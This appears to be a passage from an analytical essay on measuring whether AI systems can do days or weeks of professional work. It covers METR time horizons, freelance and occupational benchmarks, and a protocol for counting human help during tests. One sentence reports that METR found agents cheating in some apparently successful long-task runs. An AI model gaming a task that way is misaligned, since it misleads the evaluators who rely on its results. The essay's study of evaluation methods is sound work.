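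METR knew it was running out of hard tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as "nearly saturated". On 20 November it published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, where Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. The 16-hour limit applies to the older suite, but the new one also relies on estimates of human time, which are hard to check for very long tasks.

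### Objections to the tasks

A more precise horizon would still cover only certain kinds of work. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, but Anthropic's claim isn't limited to those fields. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A system with a 16-hour horizon in software might therefore have a horizon of a few minutes in some other kind of office work. Similar growth rates suggest that systems will improve in their weaker fields too, but they don't show that a system has reached the required level there.

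Critics also object that the tasks are too tidy. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real work: a program does all the grading, no task involves other agents, few tasks require the careful use of a limited resource, and very few have a penalty for mistakes. A real two-day job often has all of these complications. A person organizing an office move has to negotiate with the landlord, stay within a budget and avoid canceling the old internet connection too early.

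METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of letting a program check it. Code can pass every automatic test and still be unacceptable to any colleague. The November update included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

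OpenAI's records of its own research suggest how large the difference might be. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The curve for Mythos Preview predicts 76% to 85% for the shorter group and 64% to 76% for the longer one. The comparison is rough, because the models come from different companies and OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the human times. But OpenAI's agents still did much worse, despite five months of further progress after METR's May measurement. Their success rate also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that serves models to users.

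In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam concludes from such records that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research, and that the exaggeration is growing. His criticism is strongest against people who read a horizon as a forecast of automation, which METR itself advises against. It doesn't show that METR mismeasured performance on its own tasks.

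Another objection is that the people METR timed, though skilled, came to each task without prior context, as a new hire or freelancer would. Someone who has maintained a program for three years might fix in 20 minutes a fault that takes a newcomer four hours, and METR would record it as a four-hour task. METR says that its times probably overestimate what an expert needs, and that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do eight hours of an established employee's work. This matters because Anthropic's claim compares AI to a "highly capable employee", who has usually been in the job for a while. Evaluators could address this by giving a task from a real company's code to two of the company's own engineers and two outsiders, and timing both groups. The AI system would get the same documents as the outsiders.

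Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, rejects measuring a task's difficulty for AI by how long it takes humans. He cites a METR task to write code that matches payments across currencies and time zones, which took experts an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes. The time alone isn't enough to tell whether the task took so long because it requires difficult reasoning or because it has many small rules, and the second kind may be much easier for a model. METR concedes that human time is "a very imperfect proxy" for difficulty. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that human time strongly predicts which tasks models complete, and that agents seem to struggle more with long sequences of actions than with single steps. Human time is therefore useful for judging how models do on average over many tasks, but it is a bad guide to how they will do on any particular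 one.

A system that completes half of a varied set of 16-hour programming tasks can clearly sustain long, complicated work, so Witkin goes too far in claiming that METR's benchmark is almost useless for judging whether AI will replace knowledge workers. It is still unclear how well the system could sustain such work when the instructions are vague, a person grades the result and the subject isn't software.

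### What a test of "days or weeks" would take

In MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, an AI agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing its source code. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, says that current agents can complete tasks of this kind that would take people weeks. On the most lenient reading of Anthropic's phrase, one kind of task is enough, and that component is present.

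However, recreating a program is unusually well suited to AI, because the original shows exactly what the copy should do and the agent can compare the two repeatedly. METR found that agents were significantly weaker at work that required strategic judgment. It also found that agents had cheated in some apparently successful runs on long tasks, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it published three time horizons instead of one. Evaluators would need long tasks of many kinds, people to do them and specialists to grade them to test the claim more broadly.

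Suppose they write 30 tasks that take a skilled person one working day, 30 that take a week and 30 that take two weeks. Half of the tasks could come from fields other than software. In one two-week task, the system might combine three clinics' patient records into one database and find on the eighth day that two of the clinics use the same code for different drugs. It would then have to revisit decisions from the first day, which a series of 30 short tasks would not test.

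The people would cost the most. If three people complete each task, the human baseline takes

$$3 \times 30 \times (8 + 40 + 80) = 11{,}520 \text{ hours}$$

Some people will fail, and if a third of all attempts fail after using the full time, evaluators have to pay for 17,280 hours. Timing three successful attempts per task is worth the money, because under METR's model of the noise it reduces the typical error from a factor of nearly 3 to a factor of about 1.8. Using estimates alone would be far cheaper, but a task estimated at one week could easily take a day and a half or a month.

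Six system runs per task produce 540 results to grade, in addition to about 405 from people. If two specialists each spend two hours on every result, without knowing who produced it, grading adds 3,780 hours. That brings the total to about 21,000 hours, or more than ten years of full-time work for one person. At $100 an hour, this comes to $2.1 million, excluding the cost of writing the tasks and running the system.

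Writing only 10 tasks of each length and running the system 18 times on each would save money and keep the number of runs the same. But it would give much less information, because a system tends to succeed or fail consistently on a given task. GPT-5 did so on two thirds of the tasks near its horizon. Even 30 two-week tasks would give only a rough estimate of the success rate, as 30 tasks do for each kind of interface.

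Evaluators can save more by not measuring a horizon at all. Anthropic claimed that a system could do work lasting weeks, so evaluators could give people and the system the same two-week jobs, with a two-week deadline for the people, and compare how often each group delivers acceptable work. They would need only enough timing data to confirm that the jobs take about two weeks. The human success rate would also show whether the tasks are reasonable. If only 40% of experienced professionals deliver acceptable work, a system that succeeds 40% of the time has matched them, even though its 50% horizon would be shorter than two weeks.

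Hiring more people shortens the test only up to a point. Forty people working full time would need about eleven weeks for the 17,280 hours, and a two-week task takes at least two weeks however many people evaluators hire. Running the AI system is faster. METR usually needs one to two weeks for about 1,000 runs, including restarts and checks for cheating, though runs on longer tasks would take longer. Writing good tasks seems to be the slowest part. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says that METR was already building longer tasks, and METR published results that included them a year later.

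AI keeps improving during that year. METR estimates that the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a rate that would make it grow about sevenfold in a year. At the faster rate since 2024, it would grow about seventeenfold. A suite that evaluators design around today's best system may be too easy by the time they finish it. Chris Painter of METR made a similar point about tests for dangerous abilities in Transformer's *Going in blind*, where he said that "the water might boil before we can get the thermometer in".

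Evaluators can write the two-week tasks, pay people to do them and settle the grading rules before any company announces that powerful AI has arrived, because people's times and success rates don't depend on which AI system takes the test. They would then need weeks instead of a year to test the system, as long as they had kept the tasks private.

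## Jobs that need all the abilities at once

An AI system can pass an exam of expert knowledge, a test of computer use and a test of long tasks, and still fail a job that needs all three abilities at once. For example, a biologist might ask a system to check a published claim that a drug reduces scarring in mouse livers by 30%. The paper might come with 60 microscope images, and the laboratory might measure scars with a desktop program the system has never used. The system would have to measure the scarred area in every image, compare treated mice with untreated ones, and write a short report on whether the result holds.

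The measurements are comparable only if the program uses the same brightness threshold for every image. The system can state this rule in an exam, and it can move the threshold slider when someone tells it to. But the program goes back to an automatic threshold whenever the user opens a new image, and the system never connects the rule with the small checkbox that breaks it. At the fiftieth image, the system finds torn tissue and correctly leaves it out, but it doesn't go back and check the first 49 images for the same damage, as it should. Its report is clear and well written, but these two errors make the 28% reduction it gives worthless.

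Separate tests miss these failures because the test writer does part of the job, by specifying which setting to change in an interface task or pointing to the relevant issue in an exam question. In the biologist's job, the system has to notice on its own that a setting matters.

### Complete projects from freelancers

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index mostly from work that freelancers had already done for clients. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Each has a brief, the files needed for the job, and a professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. All but 10 of the projects are private.

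Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The *automation rate* is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. Evaluators judge the work as a whole because some work in early trials met every item on a detailed checklist but still fell short of professional standards.

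The best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% in October 2025. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Failures included a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes and a house that changed its appearance from one 3D view to the next. Each view might have passed as a separate task, but the client wanted them all to show the same house.

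Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the best rate rose to 16.1% by July 2026. Claude Fable 5 achieved that rate, while Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Fable 5 still failed most of the projects, since the 95% interval for its rate runs from about 11% to 21%. GPT-6 Astra came out two months later, so the July figures probably understate what the best systems can do now.

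The evaluators agreed with each other 94% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of their reliability than it seems because almost all the work was bad. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of it would also agree about 94% of the time. The evaluators also knew which work was the professional's. They spent an average of 11 minutes on each judgment, which is long enough to notice a corrupted file but perhaps not a subtle mistake in an engineering drawing.

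The index has no human baseline either. The professional's own work is the standard, so people score 100% by definition. The freelancers also chose which past projects to offer and may have chosen their better ones. Evaluators could get a baseline by hiring a second freelancer for each project and grading the results the same way.

### Single tasks from 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test OpenAI built from the work of 44 occupations in the largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote its 1,320 tasks. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Other professionals in the same occupation then rank the human's and the AI's work without being told which is which. Each comparison takes them more than an hour on average.

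The graders could still sometimes guess which model had produced the work, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. That is well below the figure for the Remote Labor Index, but these graders were comparing work that was much closer in quality.

The best model in the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons on the 220 public tasks. That result is too old to show what today's systems can do, but comparing it with the Remote Labor Index from the same autumn is still useful because both studies tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

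### Why the two scores were so far apart

The best score was 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Both benchmarks count wins and ties against a professional's work, so the scoring rules explain little of this gap.

The size of the jobs could explain much more. The median public GDPval task takes an expert 2.34 hours, according to *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), so the median freelance project is as long as about five of them. Suppose that a project has five parts, that a system has a 47.6% chance of doing each one acceptably, and that one bad part spoils the project:

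$$0.476^5 \approx 0.024$$

The system would complete 2.4% of the projects, almost exactly the observed rate. The close match is partly luck, because the parts of a real project are not independent and Opus 4.1 was not one of the agents tested on the Remote Labor Index. But the calculation shows that a test of single tasks and a test of complete projects can both be right even when their results differ twentyfold. It also makes the later progress look less sudden, because a system only has to improve from about 48% to 69% on each part to go from 2.5% to 16.1% on five-part projects.

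The Remote Labor Index also has much more design, 3D modeling and video than GDPval, which has many documents, presentations and spreadsheets. The agents did well on the few freelance projects that involved writing, simple data visualization or audio editing. Part of the gap therefore reflects the kinds of work the models were good at in 2025, rather than the difficulty of combining abilities.

GDPval also makes its tasks easier than a real job by putting the full context in the request. Models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues left some of that context out. The median public task comes with a single reference file, so a system rarely has to reconcile several. Neither benchmark includes work that requires talking to a client or colleague, so neither tests whether a system asks for clarification when it should.

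A system that does well on GDPval and badly on the Remote Labor Index could be very useful to a professional who divides up the work and checks each part. Anthropic's claim is about a system that does the whole job, so the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index are a closer test of that claim.

### Jobs that a script can grade

Professional graders are expensive, and *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) mostly avoids them. Its 1,490 tasks cover 55 fields and come from projects that more than 250 experts had already completed at work. In one group of tasks, the agent must plan how a machine will cut a part out of metal. A script first checks whether the cutting tool would hit anything it shouldn't, and gives the plan a zero if it would. The script then compares the shape of the part with the expert's version. Code alone grades 93% of the kinds of work in the public set,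 and an AI model helps judge the rest.

OpenAI's Codex harness with GPT-5.5 scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a test of work through typed commands, but fully passed only 24.0% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam and none in the hardest group. This is good evidence that skill with a terminal doesn't carry over to whole professional jobs, although the exam's tasks are also longer and need more specialist knowledge. *APEX-Agents* (2026), from the company Mercor, tested eight agents on tasks written by bankers, consultants and lawyers that involve several applications. The best agent also scored 24.0%.

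Scores on Agents' Last Exam have risen since then. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 45.9% of 122 public tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 at 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra at 42.6%. The gap between first and third is four tasks. On another Snorkel AI leaderboard, apparently for the earlier edition, Opus 5.5 scores 38.2% and Astra 34.2%, so the change of edition may account for five to eight points of the rise from 24.0%. Snorkel AI helped fund the benchmark.

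Scripts make the test cheap to repeat, at about $3 to $10 per task, but they limit what evaluators can ask for. The benchmark's builders give "design a role-playing game with monsters" as an example of an unsuitable task, because a script has no target to compare the result with. They suggest asking the agent to reproduce an existing game instead. The agent then has to build the game, but it doesn't have to decide what would make the game good, and such decisions are the harder part of many professional jobs. A script may also reject good work that differs from the expert's version, so a second expert should do each task and submit the result to the same script.

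### Open research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work with no answer key. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got one question, six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for experiments to write a paper good enough for the conference. One of the original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the agent's paper.

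The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in three times, to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The agents' literature search impressed the reviewers, who found the first hypotheses close to their own. They still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

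One question was how to detect when a model's incoming data no longer resembles the data it was built for. After a few of its methods failed, the agent concluded that no method of that type could work. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". The other agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five.

The agents could get criticism and run experiments, but they failed to use the criticism to guide their experiments. AI reviewers had told them about many of the faults that the human experts later found, including hand-picked data, and each agent had more than half of its model budget left. A researcher in that position would have run a larger experiment or started again, but the agents mostly added caveats.

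Two papers are a tiny sample, since a system that wrote acceptable papers half the time would fail twice in a row one time in four. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But the scores were well below acceptable, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when Kirgis and colleagues gave it one of the questions in a different harness. The result is strong evidence about those two papers, moderate evidence about mid-2026 systems, and weak evidence about newer ones.

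| Test | Work by people | Who or what grades it | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Median 11.5 hours | Three evaluators, about 11 minutes each | 16.1% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |
| GDPval, public tasks | Median 2.34 hours | Professionals, over an hour per comparison | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1, 2025) |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Often days or weeks | Mostly scripts | 45.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
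| Unpublished research questions | Months | The original authors | 0 of 2 papers (Claude Opus 4.8, 2026) |

### Finding the missing ability

When a system fails a joint test, evaluators often can't tell which ability it lacked. In the research study, the coauthors had the complete logs and still disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgment or had become stuck on an early idea.

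Sun and colleagues used AI models to sort failures. They attributed about three quarters of one agent's failures to poor understanding or a poor approach, and concluded that missing knowledge was the main obstacle. But they instructed the classifying model to record a knowledge gap if an expert would have avoided the mistake. An expert would also avoid most careless mistakes, so this rule probably exaggerates the role of knowledge.

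A better method is to test the same job whole and in parts. For the liver images, evaluators could ask the system to choose a measuring procedure, then to carry out an expert's procedure in the program, and finally to write a report from an expert's measurements. Each part starts from correct material, so an early mistake can't spoil a later part. Suppose that over many such jobs the system succeeds at 90% of the first parts, 90% of the second and 80% of the third. If the parts were independent and nothing else could go wrong, it would complete

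$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 \approx 65\%$$

of the whole jobs. If it completes only 35%, much of the loss comes from combining the parts, and more training on any one of them may not help. If it completes about 65%, evaluators should look first at the weakest part.

A pass can be misleading too, so joint tests can't replace separate ones. As with the spreadsheet script, a system that analyzed the liver images with its own code would not have shown that it can use the desktop program. Passing also wouldn't show Nobel-level knowledge of biology, because a good doctoral student could do the job.

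### How much of the test should be joint

Evaluators should start by testing each ability separately. Most of these tests take little effort to grade, and a system that clearly fails one doesn't have all the required abilities, however well it does on whole jobs. If it passes them all, the main remaining doubt is whether it can use the abilities together. Evaluators can settle that only with jobs that need all of them at once.

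An even split of the budget between the two kinds of jobs is reasonable. The exact share is a judgment call, but a much smaller share for jobs that need all the abilities at once would leave too few of them to judge the claim Anthropic made. With 100 jobs and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about plus or minus 10 percentage points. With 20 jobs, it is about 22 points, which is too wide to distinguish a system that usually succeeds from one that usually fails.

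The jobs would be a small share of the test's tasks but a large share of its cost. If they take 29 hours on average, as in the Remote Labor Index, having two new professionals do each of the 100 jobs would take 5,800 hours. The professionals would produce 200 pieces of work, and three attempts by the system at each job would add 300. Three graders spending an hour each on every piece would need another 1,500 hours. At $100 an hour, the total is $730,000, excluding computing and the cost of writing the jobs. The same money would pay for grading many thousands of exam answers.

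They can reduce the cost by reusing some of the two-week tasks from the long-task test, such as merging the three clinics' patient records, as joint jobs. They should set aside perhaps a fifth of the joint budget for testing parts of jobs separately, and spend it mainly on the kinds of job where the system fails and the professionals succeed.

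## Counting human help

Anthropic's definition lets the system seek "clarification and feedback", so a person may answer its questions during a test. Evaluators have to distinguish answers that explain what is wanted from help that does part of the system's work, which a simple count of interventions can't do. People stepped in three times during the study by Kirgis and colleagues, but only their request for clearer writing gave an agent feedback on the quality of its work.

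### Six kinds of help

Suppose a museum asks a system to turn 3,000 handwritten catalog cards into a searchable database. The curator could help in six ways:

| Kind of help | What the person does | Example at the museum |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Provides materials, accounts and instructions before the run | Supplies scans of the cards and a login for the database |
| Clarification | Answers the system's own question about what is wanted, adding no part of the solution | Says, when asked, that place names should stay as the cards spell them |
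| Approval | Says yes or no to an action that the system proposes | Lets the system delete 40 records it has identified as duplicates |
| Feedback | Comments on a draft that the system submits, without saying how to fix it | Says that visitors would find the date field confusing |
| Rescue | Corrects, redirects or completes the work | Points out that the system has merged two potters with the same surname |
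| Selection | Picks the best of several outputs | Has the system do the whole job five times and keeps the best database |

Anthropic's wording clearly permits clarification and some feedback. Setup is unavoidable, since a new employee would also need the scans and the login. Approval alone adds almost nothing to the work, and many employers require it before anyone deletes records. The wording does not allow rescue or selection.

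The same sentence can be a clarification in one run and a rescue in another. If the system asks what the blue cards mean and the curator replies that they mark loans, that is a clarification. If the curator says so after noticing that the system has listed borrowed vases as museum property, it is a rescue, because noticing such errors is part of the system's job. An answer to an approval request can also become a rescue. If the curator says "No, compare the accession numbers first" instead of just "No", the answer includes instructions for finding the real duplicates.

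Feedback is the hardest kind of help to limit, because a system could submit a draft every ten minutes and leave the curator to find all its mistakes. Evaluators could allow one round of feedback, at a moment the system chooses, and let the reviewer say only which requirements the draft fails to meet. They would count anything more specific as a rescue.

Help given during setup can also go unnoticed. If the instructions include a twelve-step plan for reading the cards, whoever wrote the plan has already done much of the thinking. A fair rule is to give the system only what a newly hired professional would get on the first morning.

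Selection can raise a success rate enormously. If each attempt has a 30% chance of producing an acceptable database, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five is acceptable is

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%$$

If a system builds a good database 30% of the time, a curator who can recognize a good one and picks from five attempts raises the success rate to 83%. If the system makes all five and chooses among them itself, no person has helped, and the 83% counts as the system's own success rate. Choosing without help is easiest in fields with an automatic check. For example, a system that writes proofs in Lean can discard the faulty ones without asking a mathematician.

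*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) defines autonomy more strictly than Anthropic does, as the capacity to operate without external guidance. By that standard, every question the system asks counts against it. But a system that guesses which of two budgets applies to a conference is a worse employee than one that asks, even though it needs less guidance. When testing Anthropic's claim, evaluators should therefore record the system's questions without penalizing the sensible ones.

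### A script for the person who answers

An ordinary colleague would be a poor choice to answer the system's questions. Colleagues want the work to succeed, and they give hints without meaning to. The following protocol reduces that risk:

1. *Write the answers first.* Before any run, the author of the task prepares a sheet of facts and preferences that the client would know, such as the budget, the spelling rules and who will use the database. A second specialist removes any answer that gives away part of the solution.
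2. *Try the sheet on people.* A few professionals do the job, and the author adds answers to reasonable questions that the sheet didn't cover.
3. *Give the client a fixed brief.* The person who plays the client speaks only when the system asks something, and answers only from the sheet. If the sheet has no answer, the client replies, "Use your judgment." The client approves any action within the agreed scope, refuses any other, and gives no reasons.
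4. *Keep rescues separate.* A specialist checks the work every hour against written conditions, for example that the system has repeated the same failed step for an hour. If a condition applies, the specialist gives the smallest hint from a prepared list.
5. *Log everything.* The log includes every message, click and file change that a person makes, with the time.
6. *Classify the messages blind.* Two coders who don't know whether the run succeeded or which system produced it assign each message to one of the six kinds. A third coder settles disagreements.

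The author writes the sheet before the run, so they cannot tailor its answers to the system's mistakes. The simulated user in OSWorld 2.0 works similarly. A human client costs more than an AI model but can cope better with an oddly worded question.

The coders need to be blind to the run's outcome because knowing it would bias their judgment. A remark such as "Have you looked at the back of the cards?" seems harmless if the run failed, but might seem like the decisive hint if it succeeded. Each coder should therefore see the log only up to the message they are judging.

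Evaluators should also publish how well the coders agree, after correcting for luck. The usual measure is *Cohen's kappa*. If $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose the coders label each message as a rescue or not, each of them labels 10% of the messages as rescues, and they agree on 91% of the messages. By chance alone they would agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$, so kappa is $0.09/0.18 = 0.5$. Their agreement is only halfway between chance and perfect agreement, so the definitions probably need more examples before the real coding starts.

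The protocol can be unfair to an unusually perceptive system. If the system asks an excellent question that no professional asked in the trial, it is told to use its judgment. Specialists can review the unanswered questions afterwards. If they find one that a good client would have answered, the evaluators should add it to the sheet and repeat the task for every system.

### Sixty percent or eighty-five

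Suppose a system attempts 20 jobs like the museum's, with eight hours for each. It finishes 12 with no human help except answers to its questions, finishes 5 more after one rescue each, and fails the other 3.

The success rate is 12 out of 20 (60%) if rescued runs count as failures, and 17 out of 20 (85%) if they count as successes. With so few runs, both figures are uncertain. Their 95% confidence intervals are about 36% to 81% and about 62% to 97%. More runs would narrow these intervals, but if the proportions stayed the same, the two counting rules would still give 60% and 85%.

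The 60% is the right figure for Anthropic's claim, since its wording doesn't allow people to correct the work. The 85% matters to an employer who will have a supervisor there anyway. If a company announces only the 85%, readers will probably assume that the system did those jobs alone, even though the company hasn't lied.

Employees need rescuing too, so evaluators should apply both rules to the human baseline. If professionals finish 13 of the 20 jobs without help and 18 with at most one rescue, the system is close to them on both counts. If they finish 19 without help, the system is far behind, and its 85% score with at most one rescue would hide most of the difference.

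A second measure is the *time to first rescue*, which is how long a run lasts before a person has to correct it. Suppose the five rescues come after 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 hours. Their average, 3.6 hours, is misleading because it leaves out the 15 runs that had no rescue. A better summary is the share of runs that would last a given number of hours without a rescue.

After four hours, 17 of the 20 runs have had no rescue, or 85%. The later hours are trickier. Suppose that six of the untouched runs finish at the four-hour mark, while the other six and the three failures last the full eight hours. The six short runs can't need a rescue in the seventh hour, because they are already over. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who leave a study early, and they use the *Kaplan–Meier estimate*, which compares each event only with the cases still under observation:

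$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of first rescues at time $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number of runs still going without one just before then. Eleven such runs are left when the fifth-hour rescue comes and ten when the seventh-hour rescue comes, so

$$S(8) = 0.85 \times \frac{10}{11} \times \frac{9}{10} \approx 70\%$$

About 70% of eight-hour runs would need no rescue, slightly fewer than the 75% that a simple count of 15 out of 20 suggests.

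This measure can distinguish two systems with the same success rate. If all five rescues came in the first half hour, a manager could watch the start of each job and then leave, but if they came at unpredictable times, somebody would have to stay nearby all day.

The time to first rescue depends on how quickly a person notices trouble, so the specialist checks the work at fixed times. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent. An inattentive supervisor lengthens this time even if the system hasn't improved. Coders should therefore log both when the error happened and when somebody corrected it.

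### What OpenAI and Anthropic count

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". In *Research acceleration*, it defined this as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks and completes ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that over half of the agents' successful four- to eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention.

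OpenAI estimated in October that its agents completed 35% of tasks of this length. If over half of those successes involved intervention, the agents completed fewer than 18% of all such tasks without it. "Intervention" might cover anything from answering a question to rewriting the code, so the rate under the museum rule could lie anywhere between that unassisted rate and 35%. OpenAI's "intern" description may still be accurate, since interns can need help, but it is a much weaker claim than Anthropic's description of powerful AI.

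Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development in which Claude has a particular role. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced this measure, the R&D Automation Index, in September. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company built the index from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to rate them. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

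The scale comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks, such as monitoring a training run, and rates how far AI has automated each one:

| Level | Role of AI | Role of people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Do everything |
| 1 | Occasionally convenient | Work as before |
| 2 | Assists with parts of the task | Mostly drive, and review everything |
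| 3 | Collaborates by doing large chunks | Direct closely, make the decisions and join the pieces |
| 4 | Leads by completing most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the output |
| 5 | Works autonomously from end to end | Little or no involvement |

At level 4, people may "correct the course", which is a rescue, so a task can count as "led" by Claude even if an engineer rescued it twice. All five rescued museum jobs might qualify, as might the twelve untouched ones. The 26% is therefore not an estimate of how much work Claude finishes alone.

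Anthropic's definition of powerful AI falls somewhere between levels 4 and 5. A system that asks two good questions and never needs correcting does better than level 4 requires. It might reach level 5 in Epoch AI's version, which allows a little human involvement. Mint describes Anthropic's version of level 5 as having no human in the loop, and Anthropic placed none of its measured work there. So a system could have the autonomy Anthropic described to the White House and still score zero at level 5 of Anthropic's own index.

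Journalists summarized the lower levels loosely. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that Claude also collaborates with staff on about 90% of their work. Mint reports that Claude either collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the work, so the 90% includes the 26% that Claude leads. Roughly two thirds of the work is therefore at level 3, where people still make the decisions.

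The jump from under 1% to 26% probably exaggerates how suddenly Claude improved. If many tasks were near the top of level 3 in February, a modest reduction in supervision would have moved them all into level 4 by August. The Slack records may also be incomplete. When an engineer repairs Claude's code without mentioning it, Claude looks more independent than it was. An agent's overnight work may also leave little trace if nobody discusses it, which makes Claude look less independent.

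Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged that standard methods are lacking and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective". Outside raters could check the index by drawing 200 pieces of work at random and rating them from complete logs. If they also found 26% at level 4, their margin of error would be about 6 points, small enough to reveal a serious bias.

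An early outside assessment suggests that the share of work AI leads is a poor measure of how important that work is. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and interviews with staff. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, summarized its conclusion in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This is compatible with Claude leading a quarter of the work, if people still lead the most important quarter. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't see which contributions are the most important.

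Approvals are becoming hard to count as well. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. A person spending five seconds on each decision would need about 1.4 million hours to approve them all. Software checks every action before it happens, and it blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system sends people about 50 urgent cases a week. In a test, evaluators should treat such software as part of the harness. A low number of human approvals would then show that a company has automated its checks, but not necessarily that its system makes fewer mistakes.

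People still have to review much of the finished work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Suppose an engineer used to spend eight hours writing a program and a colleague two hours reviewing it. Even if Claude writes the program instantly, the review still takes two hours, so the whole job is at most five times as fast. The log should record the minutes people spend reading the system's output, even when they change nothing.

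Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how customers supervise Claude Code, its programming agent, and how long the agent works before stopping. New users let it act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently switched from checking each step to watching for trouble. Counts from ordinary use therefore depend heavily on people's habits, and a company could report more autonomy simply because its customers had become more relaxed. Evaluators avoid this problem by giving every client the same brief.

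### Four years of work on an enzyme system

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years, and that the group had shared its findings with Claude.

The two statements can both be true, because "helped discover" doesn't exclude help from others. The dispute is about the findings that were shared with Claude. Scientists often build on colleagues' unpublished results and still deserve credit for what they add, so sharing the findings doesn't make Claude's contribution worthless. But if those findings already contained the main idea, Claude's work was closer to confirming a discovery than making one.

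To settle this, a reviewer could list the claims that make up the discovery and look for each one in the group's dated notes. If seven of eight claims appear in notes from before Claude's involvement, Claude contributed little that was new. If only two do, and those two just describe what the enzymes look like, Claude contributed most of the result. The reviewer would also need to know when the group shared each finding with Claude. Data that Claude received at the start counts as setup, while a comment that steered it away from a wrong hypothesis counts as a rescue.

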